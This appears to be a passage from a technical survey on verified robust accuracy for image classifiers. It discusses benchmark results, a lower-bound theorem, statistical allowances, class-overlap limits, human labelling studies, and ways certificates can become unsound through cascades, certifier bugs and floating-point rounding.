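These results are now mainly of historical interest. Evaluators now use stronger attacks than PGD alone, so the reported accuracies under attack are probably somewhat too high. For KW and BCP, Leino and colleagues used the best VRA from the original papers where they could, so a row for either method may combine results from different trained networks.

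Networks with standard training score zero because their Lipschitz bounds are very large. The bound for the standard CIFAR-10 network was about 12 million, so certifying a prediction at radius 36/255 would require a margin of well over a million. Yet when Leino and colleagues searched for the steepest slope near the test images, they found an average of about 96, although the network may be steeper in places the search missed.

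At the larger MNIST radius, KW has higher accuracy under attack than BCP (67.9% versus 65.8%) but lower VRA (44.5% versus 47.9%). A network's true robust accuracy lies between its VRA and its accuracy under attack, so it is between 44.5% and 67.9% for KW and between 47.9% and 65.8% for BCP. Because these ranges overlap, either network could be the more robust one.

We can tell which of two networks is more robust only when one's VRA is higher than the other's ERA. On CIFAR-10, GloRo's VRA of 58.4% is above KW's ERA of 56.2%, so GloRo is more robust on these test points. BCP's ERA is 60.8%, so the comparison between GloRo and BCP stays open. At the larger MNIST radius, BCP is more robust than the standard network, since its VRA of 47.9% exceeds the standard network's ERA of 45.4%, but KW's VRA is 0.9 points below that ERA. At the smaller MNIST radius, we cannot rule out that the standard network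 is more robust than GloRo, although its VRA is zero.

### More recent results

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained networks of the same design with several methods. They tuned each method carefully because earlier papers had often compared new methods with poorly tuned old ones. Two of the methods, PGD training and a refinement called EDAC, are forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples. IBP training uses interval bounds instead. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the error on adversarial examples and the worst error that the interval bounds allow. The table gives percentages, with radii in the ℓ∞ norm.

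| Data and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43 | 93.83 | ≈0 |
| | EDAC | 99.51 | 95.02 | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 98.54 | 94.30 | 93.80 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.74 | 94.55 | 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈0 |
| | EDAC | 89.18 | 72.42 | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | 35.93 | ≈0 |
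| | EDAC | 78.95 | 42.48 | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

For the networks trained with interval bounds, accuracy under attack is only slightly higher than verified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so for the IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it is known to within 0.11 points. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the IBP network has 98.27% accuracy under attack and 98.26% verified accuracy, a difference of one image in 10,000.

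A narrow range does not mean a network is better, however. At 2/255, MTL-IBP leaves 3.28 percentage points unsettled, 30 times as many as IBP, but its VRA is 8.42 points higher. MTL-IBP is certainly more robust on this test set, because its VRA of 64.41% is also above IBP's 56.10% accuracy under attack.

The entries marked "≈0" rest on much less evidence than the others. Mao and colleagues ran a solver that is complete given enough time on only the first ten test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It certified none of them. At that rate, the full test set could have taken almost four months. But a solver that could certify 20% of all images within the limit would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 11% of the time. The result therefore makes a high VRA very unlikely, but doesn't show that it is close to zero.

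### What each figure rewards

Clean accuracy counts a correct prediction the same whether or not a slight change to the input would overturn it. In the CIFAR-10 results from Chiron and colleagues, an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.95%, six points more than an adversarially trained one. Under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the ordinary network's accuracy was 0.28% and the adversarially trained network's was 61.88%.

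Empirical robust accuracy (ERA) is the share of points that a network classifies correctly under every attack tried. With no attacks, it equals clean accuracy, and each additional attack can lower it but never raise it. Chiron and colleagues measured it with AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks. Mangal and colleagues note that ERA depends on when researchers measure it as well as on which attacks they use. A published figure can turn out to be too high a few years later if stronger attacks appear, even though the network hasn't changed.

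Careless attacks raise a network's ERA, but a crude certifier lowers its VRA. For example, a certifier that always answers "not certified" is sound, but it gives every network a VRA of zero. Researchers who want to report a high VRA therefore have a reason to certify as well as they can, whereas those who want a high ERA would benefit from weak attacks.

Of the three metrics, only verifiably robust accuracy (VRA) measures provable robustness. In *MixTrain*, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and one trained for verification had almost the same clean accuracy (71.2% and 71.1%) and accuracy under attack (54.3% and 54.6%), but their VRAs were 0% and 37.6%.

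The drawback is that a network can lose nearly all its VRA while keeping much of its resistance to attack. Chiron and colleagues trained a series of networks with fixed Lipschitz constants and certified a correct prediction if its margin was at least √2 × L × ε. At ε = 36/255, the required margin is 0.8 for L = 4 and 25.6 for L = 128. Networks with a larger L can also produce larger margins, but in this series the margins did not keep up:

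| Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 | VRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |

The last network withstood the attack on almost a third of the images at more than three times the certified radius, yet the certifier could prove almost nothing about its robustness. The attack results show that its robustness did fall, but by much less than VRA suggests.

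### Is VRA unfair to adversarially trained networks?

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool, but an adversarially trained network often has the same VRA as an ordinary one. Part of the reason is that the training method doesn't match the certifier. Maleki and Adibi write that networks trained on PGD examples often do well when tested with complete verifiers, while common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some of the same inputs. A network trained with a certifier's bounds has an advantage when that certifier evaluates it. Complete verification does not always remove the problem, as the ten failures in *CTBENCH* show.

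The *CTBENCH* results seem to strengthen this objection. Wherever the table has both an attack figure and a measured VRA, the two differ by at most 3.28 points, so the attacks must have found nearly every breakable prediction. If attacks work equally well on adversarially trained networks, the true robust accuracy of the EDAC network at 2/255 is close to 72%. That would make it more robust than the MTL-IBP network, whose robust accuracy cannot exceed 67.69%.

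Attacks probably don't work equally well on networks trained in different ways. Attacks such as PGD follow the slope of the network's error, which can change abruptly wherever a ReLU switches between active and inactive. Mao and colleagues added random noise to inputs 50 times and measured the share of ReLUs that switched. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, that share was about three times as high for the EDAC network as for the IBP network. Certified training therefore seems to make a network easier to test thoroughly with attacks, as well as easier to certify.

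The attack results in *MixTrain* fit this explanation. The new attack raised the success rate by 17 points on the adversarially trained network, but lowered accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.7% on a small MNIST network trained for verification. This suggests that the error in ERA is larger for adversarially trained networks. The size of the error in today's ERA figures can't be estimated from this comparison, because the two networks were different and current attacks are stronger than PGD was in 2018.

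How much VRA might undervalue such a network also depends on the radius. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network can be at most 0.52 points more robust than the MTL-IBP network, even if every prediction that survived the attack is robust. For EDAC the possible advantage is about 7 points. Adversarial training's advantage in clean accuracy is much larger and more certain, at more than 24 points for this radius, but a ranking by VRA would leave it out.

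VRA is therefore a poor basis for ranking an adversarially trained network against a certified one. This matters less when someone needs a guarantee. Attacks failed on about 72% of the images for the PGD-trained network at 2/255, but it is not known which of those predictions are robust. Each prediction counted in the MTL-IBP network's VRA of 64.41% has a proof of robustness. A low VRA means that the certifier has proved little about a network, and a user who can rely only on proofs has to treat the remaining predictions as unprotected, even if most of them are robust.

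Chiron and colleagues enter "N/A" instead of zero for networks without a provable Lipschitz limit, because the certifier could not be applied to them. A zero could be misread as meaning that the certifier was run on every point and failed.

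## What does it guarantee on new inputs?

A VRA of 60% describes a classifier's performance on a labeled test set, but a deployed classifier receives new inputs, some of which an attacker may have altered. Mangal and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the true labels, VRA on the distribution the inputs come from is a lower bound on accuracy against every attacker who can move an input by at most ε.

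### The theorem and its proof

As before, D is the source of the unaltered inputs and F\* gives each input its true label. An attacker is any rule that looks at an input x and picks a change δ of size at most ε, possibly at random. Drawing inputs from D and applying the attacker's changes produces a new distribution, D′. The theorem is that, for every such attacker,

VRA(D) ≤ accuracy on D′.

The proof takes four steps:

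1. Accuracy on D′ is the probability that F(x + δ) = F\*(x + δ), because the classifier has to match the true label of the altered input.
2. The true label is constant within distance ε of x, so F\*(x + δ) = F\*(x). Accuracy on D′ is therefore the probability that F(x + δ) = F\*(x).
3. This is at least the probability that F gives the label F\*(x) to every point in the ball around x, since no permitted δ can then cause an error.
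4. If F(x) = F\*(x) and a sound certifier returns "certified" at x, then F does give that label to the whole ball. The probability in step 3 is therefore at least VRA(D).

Step 2 uses the assumption that the true label is constant, step 3 uses the limit on the attacker, and step 4 uses the soundness of the certifier. The published statement has a strict inequality, but the proof gives only "less than or equal to". The two sides are equal if the certifier is complete and the attacker finds every adversarial example.

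Mangal and colleagues also assume that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. No step uses this directly, but step 2 would be impossible without it. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog were 1.5ε apart, the image halfway between them would be within ε of both and would have to have both labels. Separation is necessary for constant labels but not sufficient, because the true label might still change at some point in the ball that D never produces.

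Even if some alterations change the true label, VRA is still a lower bound on how often the classifier gives an altered input the true label of the original, because steps 3 and 4 don't use the altered input's true label. If a particular attacker changes the true label of a share q of the inputs, accuracy on the altered inputs is at least VRA − q.

### From the test set to new inputs

For each test point that counts towards VRA, the proof of robustness covers every input in the ball around that point. The proof involves no statistics, except with randomized smoothing, whose certificates have a small chance of being wrong. But a new photograph will almost never fall inside one of these balls. For new photographs, VRA is an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result.

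Mangal and colleagues name Hoeffding's inequality as a way to connect the sample to the distribution. For n test points drawn at random from D, the measured VRA exceeds the true value by more than

√(ln(1/0.05) / 2n)

in at most 5% of test sets. Subtracting this allowance from the measured figure gives a lower limit with 95% confidence. The last column of the table applies when researchers test 100 classifiers and report the best.

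| Test points | Allowance in percentage points | Lower limit if measured VRA is 60% | Allowance for the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.5 | 54.5% | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 56.1% | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 58.8% | 1.9 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, while randomized smoothing on ImageNet is usually tested on 500. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any true VRA. For a VRA near 60%, the normal approximation gives allowances of about 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 images and 3.6 for 500 images.

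The calculation for a single classifier assumes that nobody used the test set to choose it. Suppose 100 classifiers all have a true VRA of 60% and researchers measure each on 500 images. Some will score above 60% by luck. If the sampling errors were independent, the highest score would average about 65.5%. Errors on a shared test set are usually correlated, which makes this overestimate smaller.

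The allowance in the last column covers this kind of selection by replacing 1/0.05 with 100/0.05 in the formula. It works only if researchers fixed all 100 classifiers before looking at any results. If they adjust the training method after each test, the later classifiers depend on the test set, and simply counting the attempts doesn't correct for that. The usual solution is to make every choice using separate validation data and use the test set once. The proofs for individual test points remain valid because they don't depend on how researchers chose the classifier.

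The estimate can also fail because the inputs change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera starts operating at night. The theorem covers only inputs from D and small alterations of them, so it gives no lower bound on accuracy for images from a different source. If 10% of the inputs come from a new source and the rest still come from D, a true VRA of 60% guarantees an accuracy of only 0.9 × 60% = 54% under attack.

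A shift that moves each input by no more than ε is an exception, because an attacker could make the same change. Faint sensor noise might qualify, but brightening an image by a tenth of the full pixel scale would not, because that is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

### Does class overlap cap the figure?

Zhang and Sun argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that no classifier can reach a VRA of 100% on realistic data, because the classes overlap. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could have on a distribution. It is above zero if some inputs could belong to more than one class. One of their examples is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind.

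Requiring robustness lowers the highest possible accuracy, even for classes that don't overlap. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with cats below zero and dogs above. A classifier that splits them at zero is right every time, so the Bayes error is zero. But at a radius of 0.1, it is not robust for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, which are 10% of the total. Moving the split changes which inputs fail but doesn't reduce their share, so robust accuracy can't exceed 90%.

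Zhang and Sun express this by spreading each input's label evenly over its ball, which blurs the classes into one another. They prove that this blurring never reduces the Bayes error. On Chan, a synthetic dataset with two classes and two input coordinates, the Bayes error rose from 5.39% to 9.66% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15.

For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the estimated upper limit on certified robust accuracy is 67.49%. The paper that gives this estimate cites a best result of 62.84%, from 2023. The MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained a year later reached 64.41%, about three points below that limit.

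This cap applies to the usual way of counting, which requires every point in the ball to have the same label as the image at its centre. Zhang and Sun point out that this label may be wrong for some of the points. If the ball around a picture of a cat contains a picture of a dog, a classifier that labels every point "cat" counts as robust, although it gets the dog wrong. They therefore propose a stricter condition under which each point must also receive its own true label.

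They estimated accuracy under the stricter condition by sampling neighbours. Accuracy fell from 60.12% to 54.26% for their CIFAR-10 network, and from 73.78% to 41.66% for a network trained on FashionMNIST (images of clothing). On Moons, another synthetic dataset with overlapping classes, it fell from 84.24% to almost zero. A larger sample puts more neighbours into each ball, so the network is less likely to classify all of them correctly.

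The cap for CIFAR-10 is much less certain than the theorem behind it. To calculate the cap, Zhang and Sun needed the probability of every possible image in each class, which they estimated by placing a small bump of probability around each known image. Wider bumps make the classes overlap more, and the right width is hard to determine from only thousands of images with 3,072 pixel values each.

Results under attack also suggest that Zhang and Sun's cap of 67.49% at radius 2/255 is too low. They found that the cap falls as the radius grows, so it should be below 67.49% at 8/255. But in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. Either AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for more than 6% of the test images,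 or the estimate is wrong.

### How far apart are the classes?

The most direct way to answer the overlap argument is to measure the distances between images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

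| Dataset | Closest pair between test and training sets | Closest pair within the training set | Twice the usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual radius, as the theorem requires. Yang and colleagues left a few bad examples out of these figures. They removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples because one image appeared with conflicting labels and another was very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

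Yang and colleagues also proved that separation makes perfect robust accuracy possible. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An image of a cat is at least 2r from every other class, so an attacker who moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class. The classifier still labels it "cat". On CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual radius.

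Building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, but a dataset contains only a sample. Yang and colleagues accept that closer pairs may exist but argue that they must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. Zhang and Sun answer that taking and compressing a photograph destroys information, so some uncertainty is inevitable. They note that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed about more than a third of the images.

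Disagreement of this kind is a weak explanation for a cap as low as 67%. Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes error before blurring is only 3.1% to 5.2% for their two image datasets, so most of the gap between the cap and 100% comes from the blurring. The size of the blurring's effect depends on how many images lie near the boundary between classes, and the estimated probabilities and the measured distances imply different numbers. The measured distances are better evidence for the test sets that researchers use, though they can't rule out that classes overlap among all possible photographs.

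Even with well-separated classes, a robust classifier may be impossible to learn. Prach and Lampert prove this in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). For any number of training examples, they construct a family of two-class problems with three properties:

- For each problem, some classifier has a robust accuracy of 100%.
- A learning algorithm can find a classifier with a clean accuracy of 100% from the training examples.
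- Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% across the family, barely better than guessing.

The theorem concerns problems designed to be difficult, so it doesn't show that photographs behave the same way. But a shortage of data does seem to matter in practice. Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert found a gain of about 5% in certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each doubling of the training set. A low VRA may therefore reflect too little data rather than overlapping classes.

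### Changes that people notice

Distances between existing images can't show whether the label is constant throughout a ball, because nobody has taken most of the images in it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this by looking for images in the ball that people would label differently from the original. They call such an image an invariance adversarial example if the classifier still gives it the original's label. In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes even though the correct label hasn't.

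They used MNIST, at the time the only image dataset on which networks were robust at large radii. Their program took a test digit and searched the training set for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to resemble that image, within the permitted ℓ∞ distance. They made 100 images this way at each radius. One member of the team also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

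Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The team counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new digit. For the unaltered digits, everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| ℓ∞ radius | Label changed, images made by the program | Label changed, images made by hand |
|---|---|---|
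| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At radius 0.3, one of the theorem's two assumptions holds on MNIST and the other fails. The closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, which is more than 2 × 0.3, so the dataset is well separated at this radius. But at least a fifth of the balls contained an image that people read as a different digit.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 images from the program, but its label matched the people's on only 63%. On the 50 images made by hand, its label matched theirs on 12%. The certificates were mathematically correct, and the network's answers stayed stable as certified, but people no longer thought those answers were right.

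These results fit the weaker bound of VRA − q. The program changed 37% of the labels, so a VRA of 87% guarantees an accuracy of about 50%. The network achieved 63%. With 88% of the labels changed by hand, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

Networks trained for robustness did worse on these images than ordinary networks did. Of the program's images at radius 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with their labels on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. There were only about 20 such images, but the pattern was similar at 0.4. In a series of adversarially trained networks, agreement with people fell as the training radius grew.

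A network can be too stable and still do well on the test set, because MNIST digits are all centred and cleaned up. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting pixels brighter than half the maximum. This count is generally a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and it remains one when pixel values change by up to 0.4. A network that relies on such clues can have a high VRA, and the test set contains no images that would expose the mistake.

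A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since it can turn a black pixel almost mid-grey. Bartoldson and colleagues used a more usual radius, 8/255, and examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. The team judged that an image still fitted its original label if at least two of the four chose that label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this test, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label.

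Those 727 images are about 7% of the test set. To estimate human accuracy on all 10,000 altered images, the team assumed that people would correctly classify the 7,371 that the network had classified correctly. Adding the measured results on the other 2,629 gave an average human accuracy of about 90%. The study is small, and its participants knew the purpose of the experiment, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, it suggests that the constant-label assumption fails for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. For those images, a classifier that agreed with people everywhere would not be locally robust, and VRA would count its correct behaviour as a failure.

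### What a norm ball leaves out

A real attacker has no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit. Moving a white digit one pixel to the left can turn nearly black pixels nearly white. The ℓ∞ distance is then close to 1, but people would still read the same digit. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. They worry that people who hear "guaranteed" will think they need no other security measures.

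Norm balls also include changes that alter what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet picture of a goldfinch in which an ℓ2 change of size 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. At that radius, a classifier must either react to meaningless noise or ignore the pineapple. The problem is much smaller at the radii researchers usually certify, around 1 or less in the ℓ2 norm, but the guarantee then covers fewer attacks.

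A better measure of distance would solve both problems, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classification itself. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image by its nearest example. Mangal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about using a second neural network to judge similarity. An attacker could fool both networks, so a certificate that relied on the second would be unsound.

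One defense of norm balls is that they set a minimum requirement. A classifier that fails against changes too small to see also fails against a stronger attacker who can make those changes and others. This argument works best for small radii and for attackers who control the digital input. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't adjust every pixel separately, so failure within the ball doesn't prove that the sticker will work. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that norm balls give attackers too much power by letting them change each pixel separately, and too little power in other respects.

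Methods for norm balls can also help certify robustness to other changes, such as rotations, where researchers can limit the angle instead of the pixel values. The lower-bound theorem holds for any set of permitted changes that keeps the true label constant, because its proof uses nothing specific to norms. For example, the set can include a 10-degree rotation of a 6 but not a 180-degree rotation, which turns it into a 9.

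## Can a reported figure be wrong?

A VRA figure is reliable only if the certifier is sound. An unsound certifier can inflate the figure by certifying correctly classified points that are not robust, whereas an overcautious one can only lower it. In the 1,000-point example, a certifier that always returned "certified" would give a VRA of 78%, equal to the clean accuracy, although only 66% of the points are both correct and robust. Its certificates for new inputs would not guarantee robustness either.

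Such errors can come from the reasoning behind a certificate, from the program that carries it out, or from the way computers round numbers.

### Cascades of certified classifiers

Suppose several networks each have a sound certifier, and each network can be certified on some inputs where the others can't. A cascade runs the networks in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. If no answer is certified, it returns the last network's answer.

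*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a cascade can be unsound even when every certifier in it is sound. An example with two networks shows why. Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the radius is 1. Network A labels points above 0 "dog" and all others "cat", while network B labels every point "cat".

- At 0.8, A answers "dog", but its decision boundary is only 0.8 away, so A gets no certificate. B answers "cat" with a certificate, and the cascade returns "cat, certified".
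- At 1.5, A answers "dog" and its boundary is 1.5 away, so A gets a certificate. The cascade returns "dog, certified" without consulting B.

The two inputs are only 0.7 apart, so the cascade's certificate at radius 0.8 is false. B's certificate is still true, because B outputs "cat" throughout the ball, but it doesn't guarantee that the cascade will keep using B's output.

Running several certifiers on one network, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* does, avoids this problem because all the certificates then concern the same classifier.

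Mangal and colleagues tested how much the flaw matters in practice with an attack that looks for nearby inputs where a different network makes the prediction. They tried it on 15 cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained in 2018. The table gives the results for five of them, in percentages. The fourth column is the share of certified, correctly classified points for which the attack found an adversarial example.

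| Data, norm and radius | VRA of best single network | Reported VRA of cascade | Certified and correct points broken | Cascade's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.54 | 96.33 | 88.71 | 11.17 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 56.21 | 65.41 | 88.87 | 7.67 |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | 43.52 | 75.58 | 44.72 | 43.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 10.47 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 50.26 | 58.72 | 2.70 | 57.17 |

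The paper's abstract gives the figures for the first cascade, rounding its reported VRA to 97% and its accuracy under attack to 11%. Cascading had appeared to improve on the best single network by less than a point, but it removed most of that network's robustness.

The CIFAR-10 results are less dramatic. Mangal and colleagues write in their introduction that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the VRA of its best single network, but their results show this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all seven on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 cascades may be more robust than their best single networks, but their certificates can't establish that, and the accuracies under attack are only upper limits on robust accuracy. A slower version of the attack cut the second cascade's accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93%.

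Voting is a sound way to combine the networks. Each network has a certain number of votes, and the ensemble returns the label with the most. It certifies that label if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

Inside the ball, a network with a certificate can't change its vote. In the worst case, every network without one switches to the strongest rival, and the inequality ensures that the winner still leads. In the example with networks A and B, "cat" has one certified vote at 0.8, which is not greater than the one uncertified vote, so the ensemble correctly does not certify.

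Voting can raise VRA in principle. Suppose three networks each have a VRA of 50% on 100 test points, and each of the first 75 points counts towards the VRA of exactly two of them. The ensemble then has a VRA of 75%. But none of the voting ensembles that Mangal and colleagues tested beat its best single network. Wong and colleagues had trained each later network only on points that the earlier ones couldn't certify, so two networks rarely certified the same label for a point, and with equal votes the VRA of one MNIST ensemble fell to 0.01%. Optimising the votes usually gave nearly all of them to one network. Networks trained separately on the full dataset had the opposite problem of mostly certifying the same points.

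### Errors in the program

Even if a method has a correct proof, the program that implements it may not follow the method exactly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray found three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues released for their Lipschitz certificates.

The most serious error affects the Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, with no special robustness, to a clean accuracy of 98.45%. They then rescaled two of its layers so that the changes cancelled out and the network behaved as before. The certifier, however, now computed a far smaller Lipschitz constant and reported a VRA of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified test points, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most about 13%. Someone could publish such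 a network online and truthfully state that a well-known certifier gives it a VRA of 98%.

The reported figure was suspicious in itself because it was only 0.03 points below clean accuracy at a radius where Leino and colleagues' own network had a VRA of 62.8%.

The problem comes partly from power iteration, the algorithm the program uses to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant. This constant is the most that the layer's weight matrix M can stretch a vector. The algorithm starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. This turns the vector towards the direction that M stretches most, and the algorithm then measures the stretch in the direction it has reached. M stretches other directions less, so the estimate is too low until the vector points exactly in the direction of greatest stretch.

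A certificate needs an upper limit instead, so Tobler and colleagues used a newer algorithm called Gram iteration. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the largest stretch. The algorithm replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the largest stretch, and repeats this several times. It then computes the Frobenius norm of the result and takes square roots to undo the squaring. Each repetition makes the largest stretch dominate the others more, which tightens the limit.

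A layer that stretches horizontal vectors by 3 and vertical ones by 2 has a Lipschitz constant of 3. In this example, power iteration estimates that constant, starting from the diagonal between the two directions.

| Repetitions | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

With a margin of 0.9, the correct certified radius is 0.9/3 = 0.3. Stopping power iteration after one repetition would give about 0.315, so a certificate at ε = 0.31 would have no valid proof. If the starting vector were exactly vertical, power iteration would return 2 however long it ran.

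A bug made these underestimates much worse in the rescaled network. Power iteration normally divides the vector by its length after each step to keep the numbers manageable. The program added a billionth to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for most layers, but in a layer with very small weights the vector can be shorter than a billionth. Each division then shrinks it further, and the estimate becomes far too small.

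The second flaw, in the comparison of scores, was that the program certified any output in which all classes had the same score, although a tie is the least stable prediction possible. The third was a rounding error that could reduce the computed Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights to zero, which would make every prediction appear robust at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires. The new certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic involves no uncontrolled rounding. They compared it with the original program on three networks trained for certification:

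| Data and ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | VRA, original program | VRA, formally verified certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.41% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.57% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.17% | 35.95% |

The flaws therefore made almost no difference to networks that nobody had tampered with. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 22 images out of 10,000. Some of those may have had false certificates, or they may be robust images that the new certifier could not certify because its Lipschitz constant is slightly larger. Using exact fractions made the Lipschitz bounds slow to compute, taking 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. Certifying each prediction afterwards took only about 8 milliseconds.

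### Rounding

Proofs of robustness usually treat numbers as exact, but computers store most of them in floating point, which rounds them to a fixed number of digits. This rounding can affect both the certifier's calculation and the network itself.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, studied rounding errors in the certifier's calculation. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly larger than the true one, an adversarial example may lie between the two. They searched for adversarial examples just inside the computed radius and found them in up to 15% of the cases they tried on an MNIST neural network. That figure counts an attack as successful if the size of the change, computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, is within the radius, but this arithmetic can itself round the size down. When they instead required a guaranteed upper bound on the size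 to be within the radius, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a reliable fix. The error depends on the number of input features and calculation steps. Jin and colleagues still broke some certificates after reducing the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each step and always rounds outwards. For many networks the errors are tiny, and an error in the thirteenth decimal place affects VRA only if a point's certified radius is almost exactly ε.

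Exact fractions, which the Dafny certifier uses, also solve this problem, but the network still runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether the network's rounding errors could make the formally verified certificates false. This wasn't obvious, because Lipschitz certificates usually leave some slack, and a certificate fails only if the combined rounding errors at the original and altered inputs are large enough to exhaust it.

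The networks ran in float32, a common number format with about seven significant digits. Murray found false certificates for all three networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A second search used unmodified test images and the standard radii from the table above, and allowed only altered images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. It found no counterexample for any certified test image.

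That result depends on the networks' rounding errors being small, which the certifier never checks. Murray next altered the networks to add a large number in one layer and cancel it in the next. With exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in floating point it loses information. For example, float32 rounds 1,000,000.3 to 1,000,000.3125, so subtracting a million leaves 0.3125 instead of 0.3.

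The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of clean accuracy, and their Lipschitz constants did not change. Now the same kind of search refuted certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radii:

| Data | Certified test images refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, since the search can miss counterexamples. A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't solve the problem, because rounding can make a network's output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, and no Lipschitz constant covers such a jump.

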